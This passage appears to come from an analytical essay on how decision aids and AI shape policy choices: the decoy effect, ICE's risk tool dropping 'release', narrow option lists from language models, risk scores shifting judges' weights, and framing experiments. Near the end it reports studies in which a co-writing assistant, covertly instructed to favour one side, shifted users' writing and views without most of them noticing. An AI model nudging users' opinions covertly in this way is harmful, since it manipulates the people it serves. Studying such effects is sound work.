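Adding an option can also change which of the others people choose, even when nobody picks the new one. Suppose the official's brief now includes the cheaper upstream scheme, which costs £3 billion with an expected flood loss of £2.5 billion, alongside the safer 70-centimetre barrier, which costs £4 billion with an expected loss of £2 billion. Now the brief adds another barrier, which costs £4.5 billion with an expected loss of £2.2 billion. It is worse than the 70-centimetre barrier on both counts, but still safer than the upstream scheme. An official who adds cost and expected loss gets totals of £5.5 billion, £6 billion and £6.7 billion, and chooses the upstream scheme, as she would have without the new option. Many people, however, would be drawn towards the 70-centimetre barrier because it is clearly better than another option on the list.

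This is the *decoy effect*. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated it in 1982 with choices between products such as cars, restaurants and beers. When they added an option that was inferior to one of the originals but not to the other, a larger share of people chose the original that was better than the new option. Kaisa Herne (1997) found similar effects in hypothetical policy choices. The explanation is still disputed. The decoy may make people care more about safety, which would be a shift in weights, or it may just give them an easy reason to choose the barrier.

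Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found the effect when numbers described the options, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products themselves. Officials usually see their options as rows of figures, so this finding is less reassuring for them than for shoppers.

### How ICE removed "release"

The clearest evidence from government comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains immigrants facing deportation. Its Risk Classification Assessment, used nationally since January 2013, is a points system rather than a language model. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it works. The tool combines official records with interview answers, rates a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, and recommends what to do. An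 officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision. At first the tool could recommend detention, detention with possible release on bond, release, or leaving the matter to the supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015.

On 5 June 2017 ICE also removed "release" from the software's possible recommendations. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect with a *regression discontinuity in time*, a method for detecting a jump in outcomes at the date of a change. People arrested in early June were presumably much like those arrested in late May, so a sharp difference in their outcomes is probably due to the removal, as long as nothing else changed at the same time. He found that the chance of release, including release on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%.

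Officers could still release anyone whom the law allowed them to release. But they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The habits of ICE staff before the change help to explain why it mattered so much. Officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but they almost never rejected one to detain. A recommendation to detain was therefore close to a final decision, and after the change the tool made that recommendation in more than nine cases out of ten. (Judges override risk tools much more freely in criminal bail cases.)

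The study doesn't isolate the effect of removing the "release" recommendation, because ICE changed several things at once. The new version also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and changed the flight-risk scores. Hausman says he cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations. The fall from 10% to 5% therefore reflects all the changes together, and some of it may have happened because the new version left fewer cases for supervisors to decide without a recommendation. Hausman also had no data on race or nationality, and he notes that ICE officers answer to their superiors in a way that judges do not.

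Koulish and Evans suggest that staff also influenced the software. In the New York area, supervisors overrode the tool in about 15% of cases involving people at low risk to public safety in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office. By May the figure was almost 40%. On this account, staff were already refusing to release people, and the June version made their practice official. ICE also judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make it match what staff wanted.

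Both accounts can be true. A gradual change during the spring can't by itself explain a sudden drop in June, which is what Hausman's method is designed to detect. But it means releases might have kept falling even with the old software, so the study is better evidence of the immediate effect than of what would have happened by the end of the year.

Earlier figures show an option almost disappearing from practice. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, written for a lawsuit over detention in New York, Hausman (2020) counted the decisions of ICE's office there. In 2014, before the tool stopped recommending bond, staff made 559 of 3,920 people eligible for it. In 2016, they made one person out of 1,524 eligible. Among people the tool rated as low risk on both scales, 40% were released outright before June 2017 and 3% afterwards. These before-and-after counts can't show how much of the change was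 due to the tool, because the government also changed its enforcement priorities in both periods and ICE revised the scoring in February 2015.

Defense One (2018) reported that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed the recommendation so that ICE's work would align with an executive order on immigration enforcement. So people, not the software, made the value judgement about liberty and enforcement, as the reservation rule requires. But they put it into effect by editing a list of recommendations, and the records then showed thousands of separate decisions by officers and supervisors, each of whom was free to decide otherwise. Hausman argues that such changes should be as open as other policy changes.

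The US government has since planned to use AI in a similar way on a larger scale. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) discusses an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" intended to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The essay argues that such a tool cannot be neutral, because it serves people with a partisan aim. Even if officials review every rule it selects and keep some of them, a list of candidates for repeal does not offer the option of making a rule stricter.

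### What language models propose

An official who asks a language model for ways to reduce flooding may get a list of options that no manager chose. The options depend on what the model tends to produce, and several studies suggest that models tend to produce similar answers.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which solutions to climate change AI models suggest. In eight families of open models, they compared each *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. They also tested several commercial models and one specialised in climate. They asked every model 64 variants of a question, such as what the most promising concrete solution to the climate crisis is, and collected 50 answers to each variant. They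 then sorted the 92,800 answers into 48 topics. Post-training changed which solutions the models mentioned most and narrowed the range, though the specialised model kept a broader one.

The researchers accept that some narrowing is desirable, since post-training should make answers more accurate and less toxic. Their prompts asked for one solution in one sentence, so the results show which option a model gives first, but not how many it could list. The researchers did not themselves compare the models with people, but they cite several earlier studies in which models' answers were more repetitive and less varied in meaning than human writing. They also cite a 2026 study by Wright and colleagues, in which 27 models produced a narrower range of claims than basic web searches did.

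Which options are left out matters as much as how many. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested prompts meant to push models away from obvious ideas, found that different models' solutions were similar and leaned heavily towards digital and technological innovation. If flood policy follows the same pattern, sensors and forecasting software would turn up on every list, moving homes or letting farmland flood would appear less often, and asking a second company's model would do little to widen the choice.

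Few studies directly compare AI models with human policy experts. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared recommendations on social security in China from human researchers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. It rated DeepSeek-R1 as more innovative than the researchers. The model wrote elaborate reform plans that involved several departments and included numerical targets and phased timetables. But the proposals from both models did not account for practical constraints, such as conflicts of interest and obstacles to implementation. The study covered only ten papers and both models are now old, so it can't settle whether humans or AI models offer the wider choice today. It does suggest that a list of options can look wider than it is, since an official given six proposals has only two real options if the other four could never get past the departments involved.

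### Whether AI can widen the list

AI can also make it easier to produce more options. An official who would once have received three options from an overworked team can ask an AI system for thirty, and ask again if she doesn't like them. As with consultations, the fair comparison is with what she would have received without AI.

Most studies of whether AI makes ideas more alike measure variety across a whole pool of ideas, so they can miss benefits to individuals. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked people to write metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed about as varied as those written without AI when people supplied the ideas and AI helped only with the explanation. Yet independent judges rated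 individual writers' work as more creative when AI had supplied the ideas. The same could happen with policy options if many government offices rely on one model. Each official might get a better list than she would have written alone, while lists across government become more alike.

Models can also suggest things people miss. In experiments on ideas for new products, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that giving models different personas and constraints made their ideas more varied. The ideas still clustered, but now in areas the human participants had hardly explored. Combining the human and AI ideas would therefore cover a wider range than either set alone, although people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas overall.

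Prompting has limits, though. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model to answer as various creative people raised the number of distinct categories among its ideas from about 19 to 23. Dong and Yakura gave models personas based on their participants' real backgrounds, but the best of these simulations reached only about 75% of the variety of the people who had written without AI. Making the models' output more random increased variety up to a point, but the only setting that exceeded that point did so by turning about one word in seven into gibberish. This study and the one on product ideas both tested creative tasks, where strangeness is often a virtue, so their figures may not apply to flood policy.

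No official will cost and compare thirty flood schemes, so even a truly varied list of thirty has to be shortened. If the system that wrote the list also cuts it to three, it is in the setter's position again. Its selection criteria then matter more than the variety of the original list, and they contain value judgements. A shortlist of the cheapest schemes and a shortlist of the fairest could come from the same thirty and have no schemes in common. In the spending example, the official needs only one figure near 50, or the ability to add it herself and have the system work it out as carefully as the others.

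An official is more likely to add an option of her own if she thinks about the problem before she sees the AI system's answer. Dong and Yakura cite earlier research in which people kept more original ideas when they used a language model only after thinking on their own. In Dong and Yakura's own results, AI-supplied ideas made individual writers look more creative, which may lead an official with a brief due the next day to ask the model first.

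## How scores and forecasts change the weight given to competing aims

A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial may see a score for the risk that he will miss his court date or commit another crime. Unlike the ICE officers whose tool stopped recommending release, she may still see every option. The score is part of p, the estimates that the reservation rule allows an AI system to supply. The weights, w, are hers, so she decides how much the risk matters compared with the defendant's liberty. But whoever built the score made some value judgements, and experiments suggest that seeing a score can also change the weights.

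### Value judgements inside a score

Criminal courts care about crime, but the records show arrests and convictions, so developers of risk scores usually predict those instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review the research on these scores in *Man and Machine*, point out that many crimes go unreported and that recorded crime also depends on how much a place spends on law enforcement. Two people who behave identically can therefore have different chances of rearrest if the police patrol one of their neighbourhoods more heavily. Rearrest is also a poor measure of harm, since an arrest for shoplifting counts as much as one for assault unless the developers separate them.

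Some scores combine quite different outcomes in a single number. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), by Green and Chen, reports an experiment on human decisions for which they built a score from the records of 47,141 US defendants released before trial. The score predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested, miss court or both. About 30% of the defendants had been rearrested or missed court, and half of that group had only missed court. A judge who thinks a missed hearing is much less serious than a new crime can't tell from the score which of the two is more likely.

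Developers also decide which errors count as worse. Accuracy, the simplest measure of a score, gives equal weight to false alarms and missed offenders. Many tools turn the probability into a category such as "high risk", and somebody has to choose where that category begins. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who would reoffend, but it also wrongly labels more of those who wouldn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical. If the cut-off is 35%, a judge may see the label "high risk" on someone who would probably not reoffend.

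Fairness requires a similar choice. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that predicts reoffending generally can't meet two reasonable standards at once. One is that its predictions that people will reoffend should come true equally often in both groups. The other is that it should have the same rates of false alarms and correct warnings in both. More data won't settle which standard matters more.

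### Whether experts can leave the judgement to others

On the usual reading of Weber, choosing to predict rearrest could be acceptable, as long as moral and political values play no part in estimating how likely it is. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't be kept out even there. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never proves completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He argued that we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because an error about the drug could kill people. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and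 whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Philosophers now call this the *argument from inductive risk*. In the best-known reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Whoever has to act can then decide whether a probability is high enough. This is attractive for government because the same forecast may serve several decisions. A 5% chance of flooding might be tolerable for a car park but not for a hospital, and a scientist who declared the site "safe" would be making both decisions.

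Rudner had already answered a version of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem returns. His answer is not decisive, since a scientist can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a separate claim about her own confidence. But an agency that uses a risk score does have to accept that the score is reliable enough, and how reliable it should be depends on what happens to people when it is wrong.

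In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and describe their evidence. In one of her cases, a study of whether the toxic chemical dioxin caused cancer in rats, pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours may exaggerate the danger and encourage needless regulation, while not counting them may leave people exposed. The final probability depends on this choice. In her view, values help determine how much evidence is enough, but they should not replace evidence.

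Risk scores involve many choices like this. Suppose a defendant went to the wrong courtroom and arrived a day late. A clerk has to record whether he failed to appear, and developers later train the score on thousands of such records. The developers could report results under a strict and a lenient definition of failure to appear, which would show the judge how much the choice matters. But they can't do this for every choice without giving her too many alternatives to consider, so Jeffrey's division of labour works only in part.

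Leaving the value judgement to the judge also depends on the psychological assumption that reading a probability, even a perfectly neutral one, doesn't change how much she cares about risk.

### Telling a new estimate from a new weight

Suppose a judge compares p, the chance that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested, with h, the harm of detaining him. She measures h on a scale where the harm of a missed hearing or a new arrest is 1. If w is the weight she gives to preventing that harm and 1 − w is the weight she gives to the harm of detention, she detains him when

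w × p > (1 − w) × h

With h at 0.4, three cases show the difference between changing the estimate and changing the weight.

| Case | p | w | w × p | (1 − w) × h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her original judgement | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.20 | Release |
| A corrected estimate | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.20 | Release |
| More weight on risk | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.16 | Detain |

With equal weights, she detains only people whose risk is above 40%, so correcting the estimate makes no difference here. Raising w to 0.6 lowers that threshold to about 27%, so she detains a man she would otherwise have released, even though his risk hasn't changed.

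The two effects can also cancel out. For example, she might guess that another defendant's risk is 45%, so she would detain him. A score corrects her guess to 30%, which would lead her to release him if w stayed the same. But if seeing the score also raises w to 0.6, she still detains him. Someone who compared only her decisions would conclude that the score had made no difference.

Early experiments on sentencing are hard to interpret. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, used fictional cases to test whether scores lead people to care more about reoffending relative to other aims of punishment. As Green and Chen describe the experiment, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence when they saw a risk assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. Starr took the results as a sign that scores increase the weight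 on risk. But the students would have changed their sentences in the same directions if they had only learned which defendant was more dangerous, without giving risk more weight.

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) describes a later experiment with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge received one of four versions of a drug case, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information. Extracts in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* give the probability that a judge would choose jail or prison over probation.

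| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same risk score made judges harsher towards the poor defendant and more lenient towards the affluent one. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan suggest that poverty can make a past crime seem less blameworthy but a future crime seem more likely. Judges without a score may have been thinking mainly about blame, and the score may have turned their attention to risk, which would change the weight they gave to each. But the researchers also suggest that judges may have read identical scores as a sign of greater danger when the defendant was poor, which would change their estimate of the risk.

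Both experiments recorded people's decisions but not their estimates of the risk. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people only to predict what defendants would do. A score that suggested a higher risk influenced predictions about Black defendants about 26% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Scores can therefore increase racial disparities through people's estimates alone, so researchers need to measure estimates and decisions together to find out whether the weight people give to competing aims has changed too.

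### Measuring predictions and decisions together

Green and Chen ran their 2021 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They analysed answers from 2,140 participants in the United States, of whom 1,040 considered whether to detain defendants before trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. In both settings, reducing risk competes with another aim. Detention may prevent crime, but it takes away a person's liberty before any conviction. Rejecting a risky loan saves public money, but such loans exist partly to help people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from banks.

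The researchers built a risk score for each setting, about as accurate as those in real use. Participants read short profiles of real defendants or borrowers, and about half also saw the score, a percentage rounded to the nearest ten. Participants got no recommendation, and a tutorial had explained that risk was only one consideration. The tool therefore gave a probability and left the decision to others, which is roughly what Jeffrey asked scientists to do.

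Green and Chen assigned a quarter of the participants to estimate risk and the rest to make decisions. They didn't ask everyone to do both because estimating risk could itself make people think more about it, even if they never saw the score. They used the average estimate for each defendant or borrower as a stand-in for what the deciders believed, with separate averages for people who saw the score and people who didn't. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same estimated risk. If the score changed only people's estimates, those decisions should not differ.

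The scores improved the quality of predictions from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for borrowers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The relationship between risk and decisions also changed, as these figures from the researchers' statistical model show.

| Estimated risk | Detained, without score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, without score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
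| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 36% | 62% |

In the pretrial setting, people became more sensitive to differences in risk. They detained fewer of the defendants they thought safer and more of those they thought dangerous. In the loan setting, they became more cautious at every level of risk. Green and Chen don't know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people already expect to think about risk when deciding on detention, but not when giving out government loans.

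The loan results look much like the cancelling effects in the second detention example. Participants who saw the score put the average risk of default at 24%, compared with 39% among those who didn't, so they should have approved more loans. But the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% without the score to 23.1% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

According to the paper's summary, changes in how people weighed risk increased the racial disparity in detention "by 1.9%" and reduced government aid "by 8.3%". Both figures are percentage-point differences from simulations. The researchers fitted models to the participants' behaviour and applied them to more than 4,000 other defendants and a similar number of borrowers. They compared the tool's full effect with that of an imaginary tool that improved predictions but did not change how people weighed risk. The detention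 rate for Black defendants was 5.6 points higher than for white defendants with the imaginary tool, and 7.5 points higher with the full effect.

The gap grew even though detention fell for both groups, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants. People who saw the score became more lenient towards low-risk defendants in particular, and the white defendants had lower estimated risk on average. Greater sensitivity to risk can therefore widen a racial gap even if defendants with the same estimated risk are treated alike.

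The 8.3 points are the difference between rejecting 14.9% and 23.2% of loan applications. "Government aid" here means the number of loans approved, not the money lent. The simulated rejection rate was only one point higher than with no tool at all, so the main loss was the extra loans that better predictions should have produced.

Participants did not seem to notice the change, so an official in their position could honestly report that her values had not changed. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much each should matter to a judge or loan officer. Those who had seen the score gave the likelihood of repayment 39 points on average, and the others gave it 41, which is not a significant difference. In the pretrial setting, the two groups also gave nearly the same number of points to keeping dangerous people off the streets.

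### How strong the evidence is

The conclusion that the weights changed assumes that the people deciding on loans had similar beliefs about default risk to a separate group who estimated it. People who estimated the risk without a score gave an average of 39%, although only about 15% of the borrowers had defaulted. Those deciding on loans may have had a lower figure in mind. If so, the score lowered their estimates by less than the researchers assumed, and the researchers overestimated how much more cautious they became.

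Green and Chen reject this explanation because almost half of the borrowers whose estimated risk fell became more likely to be turned down. For the explanation to hold, the score would have had to lower the estimators' risk figures for these borrowers while raising the deciders'. But chance would also produce a roughly even split if the score barely changed the deciders' beliefs on average. The deciders did respond somewhat to the scores, since rejections fell more, or rose less, for borrowers whose estimated risk fell furthest. The 8.3 points are therefore best read as an uncertain estimate, and the true shift may be smaller.

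The pretrial result has a different weakness. Everyone shown the score saw the same number, so their private estimates probably differed less. Decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely even if nobody's weights had changed. Green and Chen consider the related possibility that the score made people more confident in their estimates, but participants reported no increase in confidence. Greater confidence would also not explain why people rejected more loans even when the estimated risk was close to zero.

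The participants were not judges or loan officers, and their answers did not send anyone to jail or deny anyone a loan. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as lay people, and the 340 judges in the sentencing study did respond to risk information. But that study also used fictional files, and its designers chose a borderline case that left judges as much discretion as possible. They warn that it may overstate the effect in real courtrooms, where judges meet the people involved and have more information. Real stakes could also strengthen the effect, because a judge who releases someone with a high score may face public blame if he commits a crime, which gives her a reason for caution that an online participant lacks.

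Just before the main experiment, Green and Chen repeated an earlier trial of the pretrial task to check whether the COVID-19 pandemic had changed how people behaved. The first trial had 240 participants and the second had 250, and the two groups detained the same 100 defendants at almost the same rates. This suggests the answers were stable, but the second trial isn't an independent replication because the same team ran both on the same website.

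Evidence from real courts is less alarming. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, partly because judges often override them. In the first randomised trial with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases, a pretrial score made no significant difference to how often judges wrongly released or detained people. This makes a large shift in the weight judges give to competing aims less likely, at least for that score. But the trial measured decisions and their results, not the judges' own estimates of risk, so it can't rule out offsetting effects like those Green and Chen found with loans.

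Giving more weight to risk might also be the better judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges there were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so following risk more closely would have made their decisions more consistent with the law. In Green and Chen's pretrial simulations, the shift in weights also reduced the share of people detained who would not have missed court or been rearrested. Someone could welcome the shift for keeping these people out of jail or object to it for widening the racial gap, depending on which they care about most.

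The loan result is harder to defend, because the shift worked against the programme's aim of lending to people banks turn away. A government could decide to be more careful with public money, but it would normally have to announce the change and answer for it. The participants had made no such decision, and when Green and Chen asked them afterwards, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. The extra weight they gave risk was therefore probably not their considered view.

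## How the wording of options changes judgement

A judge who changes her mind after seeing a risk score may simply have learned something from it. Researchers who study framing try to rule that out by keeping the facts the same and changing only the description. In the model of the flood brief, they change d and keep A and p fixed.

### The disease problem

The best-known experiment is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths.

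| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose certain | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. A student who hates gambling with lives could reasonably choose the certain programme, and one who wants everybody to have a chance could reasonably choose the risky one. Neither has a reason to switch when the wording changes. Decision theorists call this principle *description invariance*: equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. As a group, the students violated it. (Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment can't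 show which of them would have switched.)

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with *prospect theory*, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. In later work on money gambles, they estimated that the value of a gain of x is roughly x^0.88. If the same curve applies to lives, and people take the probabilities at face value, the "saved" wording gives

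certain: 200^0.88 ≈ 106; risky: ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

and the "die" wording, where a smaller number is better, gives

certain: 400^0.88 ≈ 195; risky: ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186

The certain programme therefore offers the larger gain under the first wording, and the risky one carries the smaller loss under the second. Prospect theory also assumes, as FORRT's open textbook chapter *Framing Effect* puts it, that losing €20 feels worse than finding €20 feels good. This assumption can't produce the switch by itself, because the second wording presents both programmes as losses and the extra pain applies equally to both.

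### Attributes and emphasis

A brief can also frame a single characteristic of one option, which psychologists call *attribute framing*. Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth (1988) found that people rated minced beef more highly when it was labelled 75% lean than when it was labelled 25% fat, though the difference shrank once they had tasted it. "Protects 95% of homes" and "leaves 5% of homes exposed" are also equivalent, but the flood official can't try the barrier before deciding, so has no similar experience to reduce the effect of the wording.

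*Emphasis framing* presents a decision mainly in terms of one value. Two such descriptions can both be accurate, but they aren't equivalent, since each plays down something the other stresses. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed students one of two television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a question of free speech or as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech story were more willing to tolerate the rally, largely because the stories affected how much importance students gave to public order.

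That is a shift in weights, which is hard to avoid because every brief has to put some consideration first. In the disease problem, by contrast, people care about saving lives under both wordings, but the wording changes how much risk they will accept to save them.

### How large the effects are

Researchers often measure these effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 1981 result corresponds to about 1.1. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and got 0.60, so the effect is real but about half its original size. Even so, the disease problem produces an unusually strong effect. Anton Kühberger (1998) combined 136 papers on framing and risky decisions, using many different tasks, and found an average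 of only about 0.3.

For political questions, the broadest evidence is *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments. Framing had medium-sized effects on people's political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. The effects were also small in more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars had supposed.

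The weak effect on behaviour is less reassuring when the people affected are officials. A voter who comes to favour more flood spending may never act on that view, but the government acts on an official's judgement once the official signs the brief.

### Politicians and officials

Two studies tested whether people who make policy for a living see through the wording. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) gave the disease problem to sitting politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) gave a version of it to staff of the World Bank and of the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran British foreign aid.

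| Group | Chose the risky programme, "saved" wording | Chose the risky programme, "die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1981 | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| 154 politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 1,557 citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 |
| 2,591 World Bank and DfID staff | 22% | 65% | 43 |

The figures for politicians and citizens are estimates from a statistical model in the first study's *Supporting Materials*. The politicians took the risk somewhat more often than the citizens, but the wording moved both groups by a similar amount. The sample of politicians was small and included only 29 Israelis, too few to show a reliable effect in that country. Conservatives made up about a third of the Canadian sample, although they held more than half the seats. However, a separate experiment in Sheffer and Loewen's *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*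 also found that gain and loss wording changed the risk preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States.

Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians were more likely than citizens to stick with a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo. Whoever writes a brief often has some freedom over that label. For example, if the government has announced an upstream storage scheme but not yet begun it, the writer could call it "the current plan" or "a proposed change".

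The staff experiment has a flaw in its wording. The "saved" version stated that the disease would infect 12,000 people, but not that those who weren't saved would die. A reader could therefore imagine them recovering, in which case the two versions would not be equivalent. Banuri and colleagues argue that this reading should have made the risky option more attractive under the "saved" wording and so narrowed the gap, but the gap was still wide.

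The researchers also tested whether discussion reduces the effect of wording. At a retreat, 81 DfID economists answered alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon. When they answered alone, those who read about deaths were 17% more likely to choose the risky option than those who read about lives saved. Discussion did not reduce the difference.

Discussion seemed to help more on another task. In the main survey, staff had read a table of results from a study. When the table was labelled as a study of a skin cream, 65% of them interpreted the numbers correctly. When the same numbers were labelled as results on the minimum wage, only 45% did, and people were more often right when the correct answer suited their views on inequality. At the retreat, working in pairs raised accuracy on this task by 12%, although having seen the question before may also have helped. Banuri and colleagues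 suggest that discussion helped more here because the table has a right answer, which one partner can demonstrate to the other, whereas the answer to the disease problem depends on preferences.

Another possible explanation is that the study gave both members of each pair the same wording, so neither could tell the other how the choice looked under the alternative wording. Colleagues who discuss the same AI-written brief are in the same position.

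### When descriptions compete

Most early framing experiments gave people only one side's description. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) objected that this is rare in politics, where opponents offer their own descriptions. They asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, after telling some about free speech, some about the risk of violence, and some about both. People who heard only about free speech supported the rally more than those who heard only about violence. Those who heard both gave answers more in line with their own general principles.

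Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) showed that framing can still sway people who hear both sides. They first asked people how persuasive various arguments were, then combined strong and weak ones in experiments on urban growth and on a hate group's rally. Two strong opposing frames tended to cancel out, leaving opinion close to where it would have been without either. A strong frame usually influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often. A brief that includes a vivid paragraph on flooded streets and a dull sentence about cost presents both sides, but may still favour the first.

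The timing of competing messages also affects judgement. In further experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the messages by days or weeks, and most people gave too much weight to whichever they had heard last. An official who reads an objection to the barrier three weeks after the brief might already have signed, or might overcorrect.

Ministers will hear from opponents, journalists and residents on a controversial decision, whatever the brief says. Routine decisions attract less attention, so the brief's wording may go unchallenged. It could also go unchallenged if critics draft their objections with the same AI system and get the same emphasis.

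### Writing with an assistant that favours one side

An AI system can also influence the official if she uses it to write her reasons, because it can suggest words while she is still working out what she thinks.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,506 people in the United States. Each participant wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad. These participants could accept its suggestions word by word, ask for others or ignore them.

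People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its favour in any given sentence, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Few participants let the assistant write for them. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, which suggests convenience explains some of it, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

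The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written alone, 35% agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media. The effects on survey answers were small (d of about 0.2 in each direction), compared with about 0.5 for the opinions expressed in the posts. Much of the assistant's effect on people's writing therefore did not carry over to the beliefs they reported.

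Most people did not notice that the assistant's suggestions favoured one side. Only 10% of people whose views matched the suggestions called them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views differed. More than half of the latter group still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

The experiment used a strong slant and a topic on which few people have fixed views. The survey followed soon after the writing, so it didn't measure how long the change lasted. The researchers also didn't measure opinions before the task and relied on people's later recollections. An official who has worked on flood policy for ten years might be harder to influence. But she writes far more than five sentences, and an assistant can lean one way without a hidden instruction. *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of about 2.5 million writing requests on political issues, was created because a model's ordinary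 answers can be slanted.

In a follow-up published in 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The assistant also had more influence than similar arguments presented as fixed text, so the effect didn't come only from the information it provided. Warning people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. This may be because people who are warned learn that the text is slanted but don't see what a balanced version would have contained.

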